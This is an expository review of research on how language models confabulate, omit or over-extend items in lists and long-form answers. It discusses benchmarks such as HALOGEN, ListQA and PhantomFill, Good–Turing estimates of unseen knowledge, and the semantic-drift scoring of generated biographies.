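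Ivgi and colleagues suggest that the models were "sure" of their false items, but the wording of the request may also have led them to continue. It begins by telling the model to complete the list, and it apparently came before the usual prompt, which asks for 25 items, so a model that took the number literally had good reason to keep going. The result is from 2024 and concerns chat models that were weak even then, so it is poor evidence about how a current model would respond to the same request.

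### Asking for more items than exist

One of the nine tasks in *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) has 1,084 prompts, each a request for more items than exist. A typical request is for two continents whose names contain the letter "v", and no continent has one. The prompt includes an instruction to provide only the list, or to reply "no response" if the model can't answer.

The table gives the results for all 14 models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The first column of figures is the share of prompts that a model answered when it should have declined. The next is the average share of false items in those answers. The last column comes from a related task with 1,014 prompts, such as one asking how many planets start with "m". In that task, the model states a number and then lists every item that fits, so the prompt doesn't set how many items to list.

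| Model | Answered instead of declining | False items when asked for too many | False items with no count demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 65% | 63% |
| OLMo 7B | 43% | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 87% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 74% | 69% |
| Alpaca 7B | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80% | 88% | 81% |
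| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 87% | 65% |
| Falcon 40B | 84% | 88% | 66% |
| RedPajama 7B | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| RedPajama 3B | 99% | 87% | 86% |

A model's size doesn't predict how often it declines to answer. Llama 2 answers 50% of the prompts at 7 billion weights, 95% at 13 billion and 80% at 70 billion. Mistral 7B declines more often than GPT-4. Differences in tuning are a likelier explanation than differences in knowledge.

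The last two columns are more surprising. For ten of the 14 models, the two shares are within six percentage points of each other, even though an impossible count should force extra false items into a list. Mixtral and Falcon are the clear exceptions, at about 22 points higher when the prompt asks for too many. For most of the others, the false items seem to come mainly from the difficulty of finding names that fit the condition. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and a model that first writes "4" may be influenced by that number afterwards.

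Treating every answer as a failure also penalizes correct partial answers. If a prompt asks for five planets that start with "M", the most useful reply is Mercury and Mars, perhaps with a note that there are no others. Ravichander and colleagues would count that reply as a failure to decline, and their prompt forbids the note. Their response rates therefore measure how readily a model rejects an impossible request, and are much weaker evidence of whether it can list what is true and then stop.

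### A demanded count, a false premise or exhaustion

If a prompt introduces a list of 25 planets in our solar system, a false ninth item has three possible causes: the prompt requires a set number of lines, it contains the false claim that 25 planets exist, and no true item is left after the eighth planet. Ivgi and colleagues' main experiment combines all three. Later work gives some idea of how strong the first two can be on their own.

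The clearest test of how models handle a required field is *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), which asked 13 models questions that the supplied input could not answer. One input was a viral post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and the question was how people who replied felt about it. When answering in free text, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 pointed out 98% of the time that there was no reply data. When the same question had to be answered in a form with a compulsory sentiment field, GPT-5.5 invented an answer 40 times out of 40. Ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time the field was compulsory.

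The model's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the form must have caused the fabrications. The model had the input in front of it, so the task differs from closed-book recall, but the comparison still applies fairly directly to lists. Usman found fabrication in fields that accept only a fixed set of values and in lists with a minimum length, and a numbered list that must reach 25 has such a minimum. An option to answer "insufficient evidence" helped only the frontier models. All nine open-weight models ignored it, which suggests that such an option helps little unless a model has learned to use it.

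A false premise can have just as strong an effect. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures how accurately models judge claims as questions presuppose them more strongly. With reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, judged 72.7% of false claims correctly at the weakest of five levels of presupposition but only 15.5% at the strongest. Ignorance can't explain a drop that large, because the model judged most of the false claims correctly when the question didn't assume them. Medium reasoning effort raised the lowest score only to 29.6%. Qwen 3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better at the strongest level, scoring 55.2% with reasoning and 36.5% without.

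Questions about Haru Tanemura also contain a false premise, and a model answering them doesn't run out of true items in the ordinary sense, because there were never any to give. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, reports that models treat these much as they treat rare concepts that do exist. This supports using invented subjects as a stand-in for missing knowledge, to study what a model does when it knows almost nothing. The planets are a different case, because a model that has just named all eight knows the subject and has to recognise that the list is complete.

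Models can also return fewer items than requested when valid items are plentiful. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models produce random numbers, asked for 10 or 35 values at a time. It avoided longer lists because models consistently skipped numbers or stopped early on them. A model can hardly run out of random numbers, so a short list doesn't prove that it has run out of knowledge.

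A cleaner experiment would ask about the same real subject with no number, with a number below the true total and with a number above it, and would label every line. If the first false item appeared in the same place with no number and with a large one, exhaustion would be the best explanation. If false items appeared only when the number was too large, the demand or its false premise would be to blame. To separate those two, one could ask for "up to 25" items, which sets no minimum and implies nothing about how many exist. (Chen and colleagues take another route, with lists that depend on a simple rule and need no world knowledge.)

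### Lists from current models

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested closed-book lists on a much larger scale and with newer models. Its benchmark has 9,045 questions, which human annotators wrote from 3,765 Wikipedia tables. An audit found errors in 1.7% of a sample. The questions are much harder than those about planets and ring colours. One asks which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. Others ask for several details about each item.

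The prompt states that every answer has between 3 and 10 items and forbids more than 10. The reference answers have 3 to 8 items and average 4.67. Software pairs each item in the model's list with at most one reference item, and another language model checks whether the two match. Anything without a match counts as wrong. Human graders agreed with these match judgments on 92.8% of 3,313 items. The reference comes from a single table, though, so true items missing from it also count as wrong.

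Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models. Without thinking (a reasoning step before the answer), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, with an F1 of 36.5 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0. The highest score overall was 60.7, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking set to low. The Gemini 3 models can't run without thinking, so that score doesn't show how much thinking helped.

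Eight other models were tested with and without thinking, which raised their F1 by between 2.7 and 9.2 points. Supplying the Wikipedia page raised F1 far more, by between 34 and 65 points across nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller Google model, went from 16.0 to 80.5. The instructions about list length were the same with and without the page, so they can't be the main reason for the low closed-book scores. When given the page, good models mostly list the right items and stop. The comparison doesn't show whether the facts were missing from the models' weights or were stored there but not retrieved.

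#### How many items are extra?

The benchmark doesn't report how many surplus items models write, but the sample that human graders checked allows an estimate.

| Model | Answers checked | Items per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 180 | 5.0 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 200 | 5.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 191 | 7.0 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

If the reference answers in this sample are about as long as those in the full set, GPT-5.4 averaged less than one extra item per answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 less than half an item. Only Qwen's lists were much too long, with more than two extra items on average. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also see weaker models writing longer and less precise answers across the benchmark.

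Of the 5.4 items in an average GPT-5.4 answer, roughly 3.5 were false. Even a list of the right length would have contained about three false items, because the model produced fewer than two correct ones. In one answer to the Silwerskerm question, a model listed the right number of films, four, but only three had won. The fourth, *Wonderlus*, had only been nominated, and the list omitted the winner *Kanarie*.

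Counting only the items beyond the correct length would therefore miss most of the problem. Some of the false items in a normal-length list may come after the model has run out of true ones, and others may come from wrong associations in its weights. *Wonderlus* was the first film in that answer. Without accuracy by position, we can't tell from the benchmark how often each happens.

Better stopping could have raised GPT-5.4's average F1 on the sample from the graders' figure of 0.35 to at most 0.54. If the model had kept every correct item and dropped every false one, its precision would have been 1, but its recall would still have been 0.37. Such perfect filtering would have helped a good deal, though not nearly as much as giving the model the page.

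#### Little reason to stop

The scoring hardly rewards that sense. A model that declines to answer gets zero, the same as one that lists ten false items, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't reward abstention. Under the half-of-F1 rule, adding an item to an answer that scores 0.365 raises the score on average if the item has more than about an 18% chance of being right.

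The minimum of three items also encourages guessing, because a model that can recall only one or two must add at least one guess to meet it. One question has four correct answers, the years in which works by the singer Dua Lipa received a particular nomination. A model gave two of them and stopped. Its F1 was 0.67, well above the average for any model, but its formatting score was zero because the list was too short.

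Models do sometimes list fewer than three items, and instruction tuning seems to make this more common. The share of answers with too few items was 3.6% for the base version of Gemma 4 31B and 29.0% for the tuned version. For Qwen 3.5 35B, the share rose from 10.2% to 20.2%. The base models saw five example lists first and the tuned models saw none, which may explain some of the difference. In most of the 2024 results, by contrast, tuned models filled their lists with more false items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning may have made the models more conservative.

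Thinking has no consistent effect on where a list ends. It reduced the share of short lists from 20.2% to 0.7% for Qwen 3.5 35B but raised it from 14.0% to 21.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Opus 4.6 gave short lists about as often with thinking as without. Its precision rose with thinking from 45.6% to 50.8% on a lenient text-matching measure, so thinking apparently helped it choose better items rather than stop sooner.

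The number of correct answers makes little difference to the scores. All the models Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared did better on questions with exactly three correct items than on questions with more, but typically by only one to three points, and performance was fairly stable from four items to eight. This is consistent with the models making errors because they don't know the subject well enough. These results don't show what happens when a model has named everything it knows on an easy subject, because the questions are hard and the lists are short.

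The published examples show that the old pattern still occurs. The 2022 film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won four Academy Awards. Qwen 3.5 35B listed all four and then added a false fifth, for visual effects. The larger Qwen 3.5 122B also listed all four, but put two false awards, Best Picture and Best Director, at the top of its list and a third at the end.

On another question, about large stadiums that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, Qwen 3.5 35B named three that qualify and then Angel Stadium, which opened in 1966. Partway through that entry, it wrote that only the first three counted, then listed them again. It omitted two other stadiums that qualify.

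## What models know but leave off the list

Qwen 3.5 35B left two qualifying stadiums off its list. We can't tell from the list alone whether it never learned about them or stored the facts but failed to retrieve them. A task that requires no memory can at least show how often models leave out items they have been given.

### Fifteen words and a simple rule

Chen and colleagues gave models 15 English words and one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th" or ends in "s". In one version of the task, the model had to list every word that fit the rule. Under the double-letter rule, for example, it should list "balloon" and leave out "garden". In a second version, it considered one word at a time and answered yes or no. In a third, it wrote the rule as a short Python function, which the researchers ran on the 15 words. The table gives the average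 scores on 240 sets of words for four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from 2024.

| Model | F1 when listing | F1 when judging | F1 with the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | not tested |

The prompt contains both the rule and every candidate, so no answer depends on facts about the world. Listing and judging differ only in what the model has to write. Larger models did better at both, but models of every size did worse at listing than at judging. Even the smallest model could restate the rule correctly, as its near-perfect code shows.

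A judging score of 0.77 is far from perfect, so some of the listing errors must come from misjudging individual words. Chen and colleagues also ran the test with numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime", which are easier to judge. Qwen2.5 72B judged every number correctly, but its lists scored only 0.787, so the shortfall must come from writing the list.

A model can score low on listing without stopping too soon. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B wrote 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 belonged on the list, and its F1 was 0.384. This means it wrote two or three correct words and about six wrong ones, so its lists were both too long and incomplete. The 3B model often failed even to copy, and 42% of the words it wrote weren't among the 15 it was given.

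To see how much the stopping decision matters, the researchers replaced the list with a form containing all 15 words, each to be marked true or false, so the model didn't have to decide when to stop. This raised the 14B model's F1 from 0.396 to 0.528, about a third of the way to its judging score. The 3B and 7B models gained less, and the 7B model failed to fill in the form properly 12% of the time. Stopping therefore explains less than half of the gap between listing and judging in these models.

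The 72B model behaved differently in a similar test. It scored 0.483 with ordinary lists, 0.714 when it had to label every word yes or no in a single answer, and 0.718 when it judged each word separately. The gain from labelling may not come only from removing the decision about when to stop, because labelling also makes the model write a verdict on each word before it moves to the next.

Reasoning before the answer lets a model do the same thing. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 at listing and 0.932 at judging. With low-effort reasoning, it scored 0.976 at listing and 0.984 at judging, which nearly closes the gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.881 to 0.964 at listing. Chen and colleagues infer that the model applies the rule to each candidate in its reasoning and then lists the ones that passed.

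This may not help much with a closed-book list, where the model has to recall candidates before it can go through them. In the study's closest task, the researchers asked models for every English word with a given meaning and compared the answers with WordNet, a lexical database. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet lists "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The 14B model gave the first two, left out "pilot" and added words such as "prototype" and "template". Across the task, the share of WordNet's words that models listed rose from 23% at 3B to 58% at 72B. The researchers didn't run this task with reasoning.

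### Judging is unstable too

A correct yes doesn't prove that the model knew the item all along, because models can change their answers for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models more than 60 million questions about whether an item belonged to a set of three or four items printed in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 32B. The models got roughly 800,000 questions wrong, even though a child could answer them.

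Reordering the items sometimes changed the answer. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that a set of hearts, clubs and spades doesn't contain "East", but was wrong when spades came before clubs. Different models also did better with different wordings of the same question.

Five of the seven models were more likely to accept an absent item if it belonged with the others, such as "North" alongside south, west and east. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted 1.5% of these items, compared with 0.6% of items from a different set. This tendency would be a problem when checking a list for confabulations, since those are usually plausible too.

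These error rates are too small to explain the gap that Chen and colleagues found. But they make a single yes weak evidence about what a model knows, so a careful test should repeat the question with different wording.

### Why omissions are hard to find by checking

Suppose a model lists blue, yellow, black and green as the colours of the Olympic rings. A checker that judges every listed colour correctly will approve all four, just as it would if the rings had only those colours. It would reject white if the model had listed it, but to find the omission it has to come up with red itself, which the model failed to do.

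Chen and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfect judge can't certify that a list is complete unless it checks every possible candidate or has outside information, such as the number of correct items. Knowing that there are five colours would reveal that one is missing, but not which one.

Models were also asked to correct 240 lists of synonyms. Some lists were left unchanged, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. Qwen2.5 14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary words for each list that was already complete, compared with 1.2 for the 14B model.

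GPT-5.1 did the same task on the lists of words that fit a rule. The prompt showed all 15 candidates, so the model could find an omission by checking them again. It caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed something from 64% of the lists that were already correct and added something to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues get 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero. The subtraction seems too harsh, because adding any word to a correct list counts as a false alarm, while a success requires adding the exact word that was removed. The unadjusted figures still show that omissions are harder to find.

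If reviewers mostly delete things, the lists that pass review will have few false items and many omissions. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system they ran, which used ten models to produce 43,227 scored items for school tests. Each fill-in-the-blank question needed a complete list of acceptable answers. Among 2,586 failed fill-in-the-blank items, a commercial evaluator flagged 316 for a missing answer and 33 for a wrong one.

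The ratio of about ten to one is weak evidence. When the evaluator graded the same items again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on open questions, and the researchers say the ratio indicates only a direction. The answer lists had also been reviewed before the evaluator saw them. False answers became rarer and omissions more common with each round of review, so the ratio doesn't describe what the models first wrote.

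### Estimating what a model hasn't listed yet

An item missing from one list may turn up in the next. When Chen and colleagues sampled lists from Qwen2.5 72B, a single list contained 54% of the words that fit the rule, and 16 lists together contained 84%. They knew how many words fit the rule, but nobody knows how many facts a model's weights contain, so researchers have to estimate that total.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model knows but doesn't list. It applies a smoothed version of the Good–Turing estimate to items that appear once in a model's answers, much as an ecologist estimates how many species a survey has missed. Kalai and Vempala had applied the Good–Turing estimate to facts that appear once in training data. The method has five steps.

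1. Ask the model for a list of theorems many times, with random sampling.
2. Look up every name and discard those that don't match a real theorem.
3. Merge different names for the same theorem.
4. Count how many theorems appeared exactly once, exactly twice and so on.
5. Use those counts to estimate how many new theorems would appear if the sampling continued.

If $n_s$ is the number of theorems that appeared exactly $s$ times, and the extra sampling would be $t$ times as large as the original, the estimate is

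$$\text{new theorems}=\sum_{s=1}^{k}h_s\,n_s,\qquad h_s=-(-t)^s\,P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\right)\ge s\right)$$

$\mathrm{Bin}(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1})$ is the number of successes in $k$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. The researcher chooses $k$, which also sets the highest count the formula uses.

Suppose a model has listed 44 different theorems: 16 once, 8 twice, 8 three times and 12 more than three times. We want to know how many new ones would appear if we doubled the sample, so $t=1$. With $k=3$, the weights $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are 7/8, −1/2 and 1/8. The estimate is 14 − 4 + 1, or 11 new theorems. The total would be 55, of which the model has already listed 80%.

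The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Assume that each theorem turns up at random, on average $\lambda$ times per batch of answers. The probability that it is absent from one batch and present in a second of the same size is

$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda})=\lambda e^{-\lambda}-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}e^{-\lambda}+\frac{\lambda^3}{6}e^{-\lambda}-\dots$$

The terms on the right are the probabilities of seeing the theorem exactly once, twice and three times in the first batch. When we sum over all theorems, we can replace these probabilities with the observed counts, which gives $n_1-n_2+n_3-\dots$ For a second batch $t$ times as large, the terms are multiplied by $t, t^2, t^3, \dots$ They quickly become very large, and the binomial factor limits their size.

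Li and colleagues asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They then set $t$ to 100. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Theorems listed | Estimated total | Diseases listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
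| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

GPT-4o listed fewer theorems than GPT-3.5, but its estimated total is higher because the number of theorems drops more steeply between those it listed rarely and those it listed often.

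Some of these totals can't be accurate counts of what the models know. By these estimates, Mistral 7B, a small model, knows six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A likelier explanation is that Claude kept repeating the same famous theorems. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually list in response to one prompt, so it misses any that the prompt doesn't bring up, however well the model knows them. In the researchers' own tests, clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total.

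Extrapolating 100 times beyond the data is also risky. When the researchers hid part of their data and predicted it from the rest, the predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest. At $t=100$ and $k=8$, the setting for most of the models, each theorem seen once adds 7.7 to the estimate, each seen twice subtracts 26.4, and each seen three times adds 52.4. A few miscounted theorems can therefore change the estimate by hundreds.

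#### Keeping false items out

The second step has to remove confabulations before anyone counts the items. Any that remain are especially harmful because invented names tend to vary from one answer to the next. Many will therefore appear only once, and in the formula, items that appear only once raise the estimate of how many have yet to appear.

For theorems, Li and colleagues looked for a match in Wikipedia, then in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, and then in ProofWiki, a collection of proofs. The figures in the table include only entries whose names contain the word "theorem". For diseases, they required a close match to a name or synonym in the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue.

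This should remove most invented names, but it checks only whether a name is real, so a model gets credit for a lucky guess and doesn't have to state what the theorem says. The filter also depends on outside sources, and the model's own judgement doesn't seem to be a good substitute. When Chen and colleagues pooled ten sampled lists and had the same model judge every word, the result was no better than a single list at three of four model sizes and only marginally better at the fourth.

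### Stored but hard to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately, one fact at a time. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text up to the answer, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about that sentence. They called a fact encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

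A fact has to pass a harder test to count as known. Without seeing any source text, the model must answer four questions about it correctly, each more than half the time. For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two questions ask in different words where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking.

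Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests with about 100 words of helpful context, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four tests without that context. If a model independently had a 95% chance of passing each test, it would pass all four only 81% of the time. The context might also let a model work out a fact it hadn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

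Comparisons that use the same test throughout avoid most of these problems. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. Most models did at least as well in reverse on multiple-choice questions, so the difficulty lies in producing the answer.

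This matters for lists because many list questions reverse the direction in which a fact was written. An article about a film may mention an award it won, whereas a list question gives the award and asks for the films. To answer, a model has to retrieve several facts in the harder direction.

In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

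### Asking for everything a model knows

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested 20 models with a more open request, asking for all the facts they knew about a subject. They compared the answers with about 110 facts per subject from Wikipedia and other web pages. No model covered more than 35% of these facts, although precision was often high. GPT-5.4, for example, had a precision of 84.4% and a recall of 26.4%.

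The researchers conclude that omissions limit models more than errors do. But low recall here doesn't prove that the models knew the missing facts. The web pages contain a lot of minor detail, and under the prompt, a less popular subject may need only 5 or 10 facts.

At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 evidently left out many facts it could produce. It gave an average of 11 facts per subject and returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects. At high effort, it gave an average of 23 facts and returned only 15 empty lists. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. By a rough calculation from these averages, about two-thirds of the extra facts were correct. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed little with reasoning effort.

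Suggesting a larger number of facts in the prompt also brought out more true ones, but it lowered precision. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, while its precision fell from 77.7% to just over 70%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell further, from 68.6% to between 49% and 55%.

Some omissions may be an intended result of training. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model cautious about people. When they asked about 100 subjects that don't exist, GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

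Models also leave things out when there are only two answers to give. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for instance, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts 52.4% of the time and only one 45.3%. A model that gives only one may be choosing the better-supported account. In two published examples, a model could clearly recall both answers, because it gave both without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and dropped the other.

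### Is missing knowledge the bottleneck?

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran take the low closed-book scores on ListQA as a sign that models are limited mainly by what they know. Models scored so much higher when given the Wikipedia page that difficulty writing out a list, as in the 15-word experiment, cannot be the main cause of the low scores.

Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models have stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested, so failure to retrieve stored facts could account for many of the items missing from the models' ListQA answers.

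The effect of thinking suggests instead that models never stored most of the items they leave out. In the sample that human graders checked, GPT-5.4 listed about 37% of the correct items and missed the other 63%. If it had stored all the missing items but found them hard to recall, and thinking recovered 40% of them, the low end of what Calderon and colleagues found, recall would rise by 25 points. If it had stored none of them, a recovery rate of 5% to 20% would raise recall by 3 to 13 points. On ListQA, thinking raised the F1 of the eight models tested with and without it by 2.7 to 9.2 points, which fits the second case much better. The comparison is crude because it mixes different models and scores, and thinking may help less with lists than with single answers.

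The two benchmarks may also differ in how obscure their facts are. ListQA's answers come from tables, including one on a South African film award. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from running text and kept only facts with a single clear answer. A model could easily have stored 95% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark but a far smaller share of those in ListQA.

So knowledge may be the bottleneck for ListQA, but the benchmark doesn't establish that. Someone could test the claim by showing models each table up to a missing entry and asking them to fill in that entry, as Calderon and colleagues did with sentences. Entries that a model can fill in but leaves off its list would be failures of recall, and most of the other missing entries would be gaps in its knowledge.

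## Experiments on long-form answers

Because a biography has no numbered lines to fill, a model writing one can end a paragraph, move to another part of the person's life or add vague praise. The failure seen in lists might therefore not occur in prose. To test this, researchers split texts into atomic facts, check each one and record where in the text it appeared.

### Where a text turns from true to false

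Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, wanted to measure how cleanly a text divides into true facts followed by false ones, a pattern they call semantic drift. Their score considers every place where one could cut the text in two. For each cut, it averages the share of facts before the cut that are true and the share after it that are false. The highest average is the text's score, and the cut that produces it is the drift point. For a text with $N$ facts,

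$$\text{drift score}=\max_{k}\;\frac12\left(\frac{\text{true facts among the first }k}{k}+\frac{\text{false facts among the other }N-k}{N-k}\right)$$

Suppose a biography has ten facts, in this order: true, true, true, false, true, true, false, false, false, true. The best cut comes after the sixth fact. Five of the six facts before the cut are true (0.83) and three of the four after it are false (0.75). The score is the average of these two fractions, 0.79. Spataru and colleagues had the base model Llama 2 70B write 500 biographies, and the average score was 0.78.

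That average is less impressive than it looks, because the score uses whichever cut gives the highest value. If we shuffle the ten facts, the last one will be false 40% of the time. Any such order scores at least 0.83, since the cut just before the last fact has six true facts out of nine before it and one false fact after it. The full definition allows for a minimum number of facts on each side of the cut, but even with a minimum of three, 31 of the 210 possible orders, or 15%, score at least as high as the example. Spataru and colleagues expect a text with no clear separation between true and false facts to score about 0.5, which is too low.

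Real biographies contain more than 40 facts on average, so chance has less influence on their scores. The researchers measured that influence with a permutation test. They took the 40% of biographies that scored at least 0.75, shuffled the true and false labels in each one 1,000 times, and counted how often a shuffled version scored as high as the original. The main text gives the average probability as below 0.02, but the appendix gives it as below 0.02%, a limit a hundred times lower.

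Either figure would be convincing for these biographies, because random order would have given an average of roughly 0.2 or more, even after selecting for high scores. But the test covers only that 40%, so it doesn't support the paper's statement that most of the biographies show a significant separation.

The score is also a poor way to compare models. Falcon-7B scored 0.77 and GPT-4 scored 0.78, though only 25% of Falcon-7B's facts were true, compared with 54% of GPT-4's.

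Some of the texts closely resemble over-long lists. One biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand says she is a former flight attendant, which is true. It then calls her a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World, each in a separate sentence.

### Ending the biography early

If true facts tend to come first, a shorter text should be more accurate. Spataru and colleagues tried several stopping rules on the Llama 2 biographies. One ended the text as soon as the end token was among the five or ten most probable next tokens. Another compared each sentence with the most similar sentences in three more biographies of the same person by the same model, and ended the text when the mismatch exceeded the first sentence's by a set percentage. For comparison, they also cut each text at its true drift point, which requires knowing which facts are false.

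| Where the text ends | Facts | Share true | True facts kept | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the length limit | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% | −4.8 |
| At the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% | 6.3 |
| End token in the top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% | 2.3 |
| End token in the top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% | 2.2 |
| Mismatch up 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 58.4% | 5.2 |
| Mismatch up 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 34.7% | 3.9 |

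The last column, calculated from the averages in the second and third columns, is the score under the $L=1$ rule, which subtracts a point for each false fact. Every early ending scores higher than the full text under that rule. With no penalty for errors, the full text would score highest by a wide margin, since it contains almost 20 true facts.

Stopping at the drift point discards 58% of the true facts. By the same averages, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 82% before that point to 34% after it, so the model was still producing some true facts.

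The end token's rank seems to be a weak signal. At about 70% accuracy, the mismatch rule kept nearly twice as many true facts as the end-token rule. The trials also lack the obvious control of cutting every biography after the same number of facts. Since openings are more accurate anyway, a fixed cutoff might have worked just as well as waiting for the end token to become likely.

### The cost of 400 more words

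Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested a stronger model, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They requested biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Their software checked each fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, against a Google search. Precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

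These averages also allow a rough estimate of how accurate the added text was. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, and a long biography starts with much the same facts as a short one, then the second hundred words are about 90% accurate and the next three hundred about 89%. Almost all of the decline comes right after the opening. Separate figures for individual sentences show the same pattern, with precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

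A biography usually opens with the person's occupation and date of birth, which many sources repeat. GPT-4o apparently began with facts like these that were unusually easy to get right, and its error rate then leveled off at about one fact in ten. There is no sign in these numbers that it ran out of knowledge before 500 words.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main cause is "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses its reliable facts first and then fills the remaining length with doubtful ones. They compared this with error propagation, in which one false fact leads to others, and with the long-context explanation, in which models become less accurate simply because they have more text to take into account.

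#### Error propagation

The researchers marked each fact in a biography as 0 if true and 1 if false, then calculated how strongly the marks correlated between facts at different distances from each other. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts two or more places apart, so errors don't seem to accumulate.

The same result counts against the idea that models run out of true things to say at a sharp point. Suppose the first half of every biography were entirely true and 20% of the facts in the second half were false. Every false fact would then be in the second half, so the accuracy of facts several places apart would also correlate at nearly 0.1. A gentler rise in the error rate, from 5% to 15%, would produce a correlation too weak to detect.

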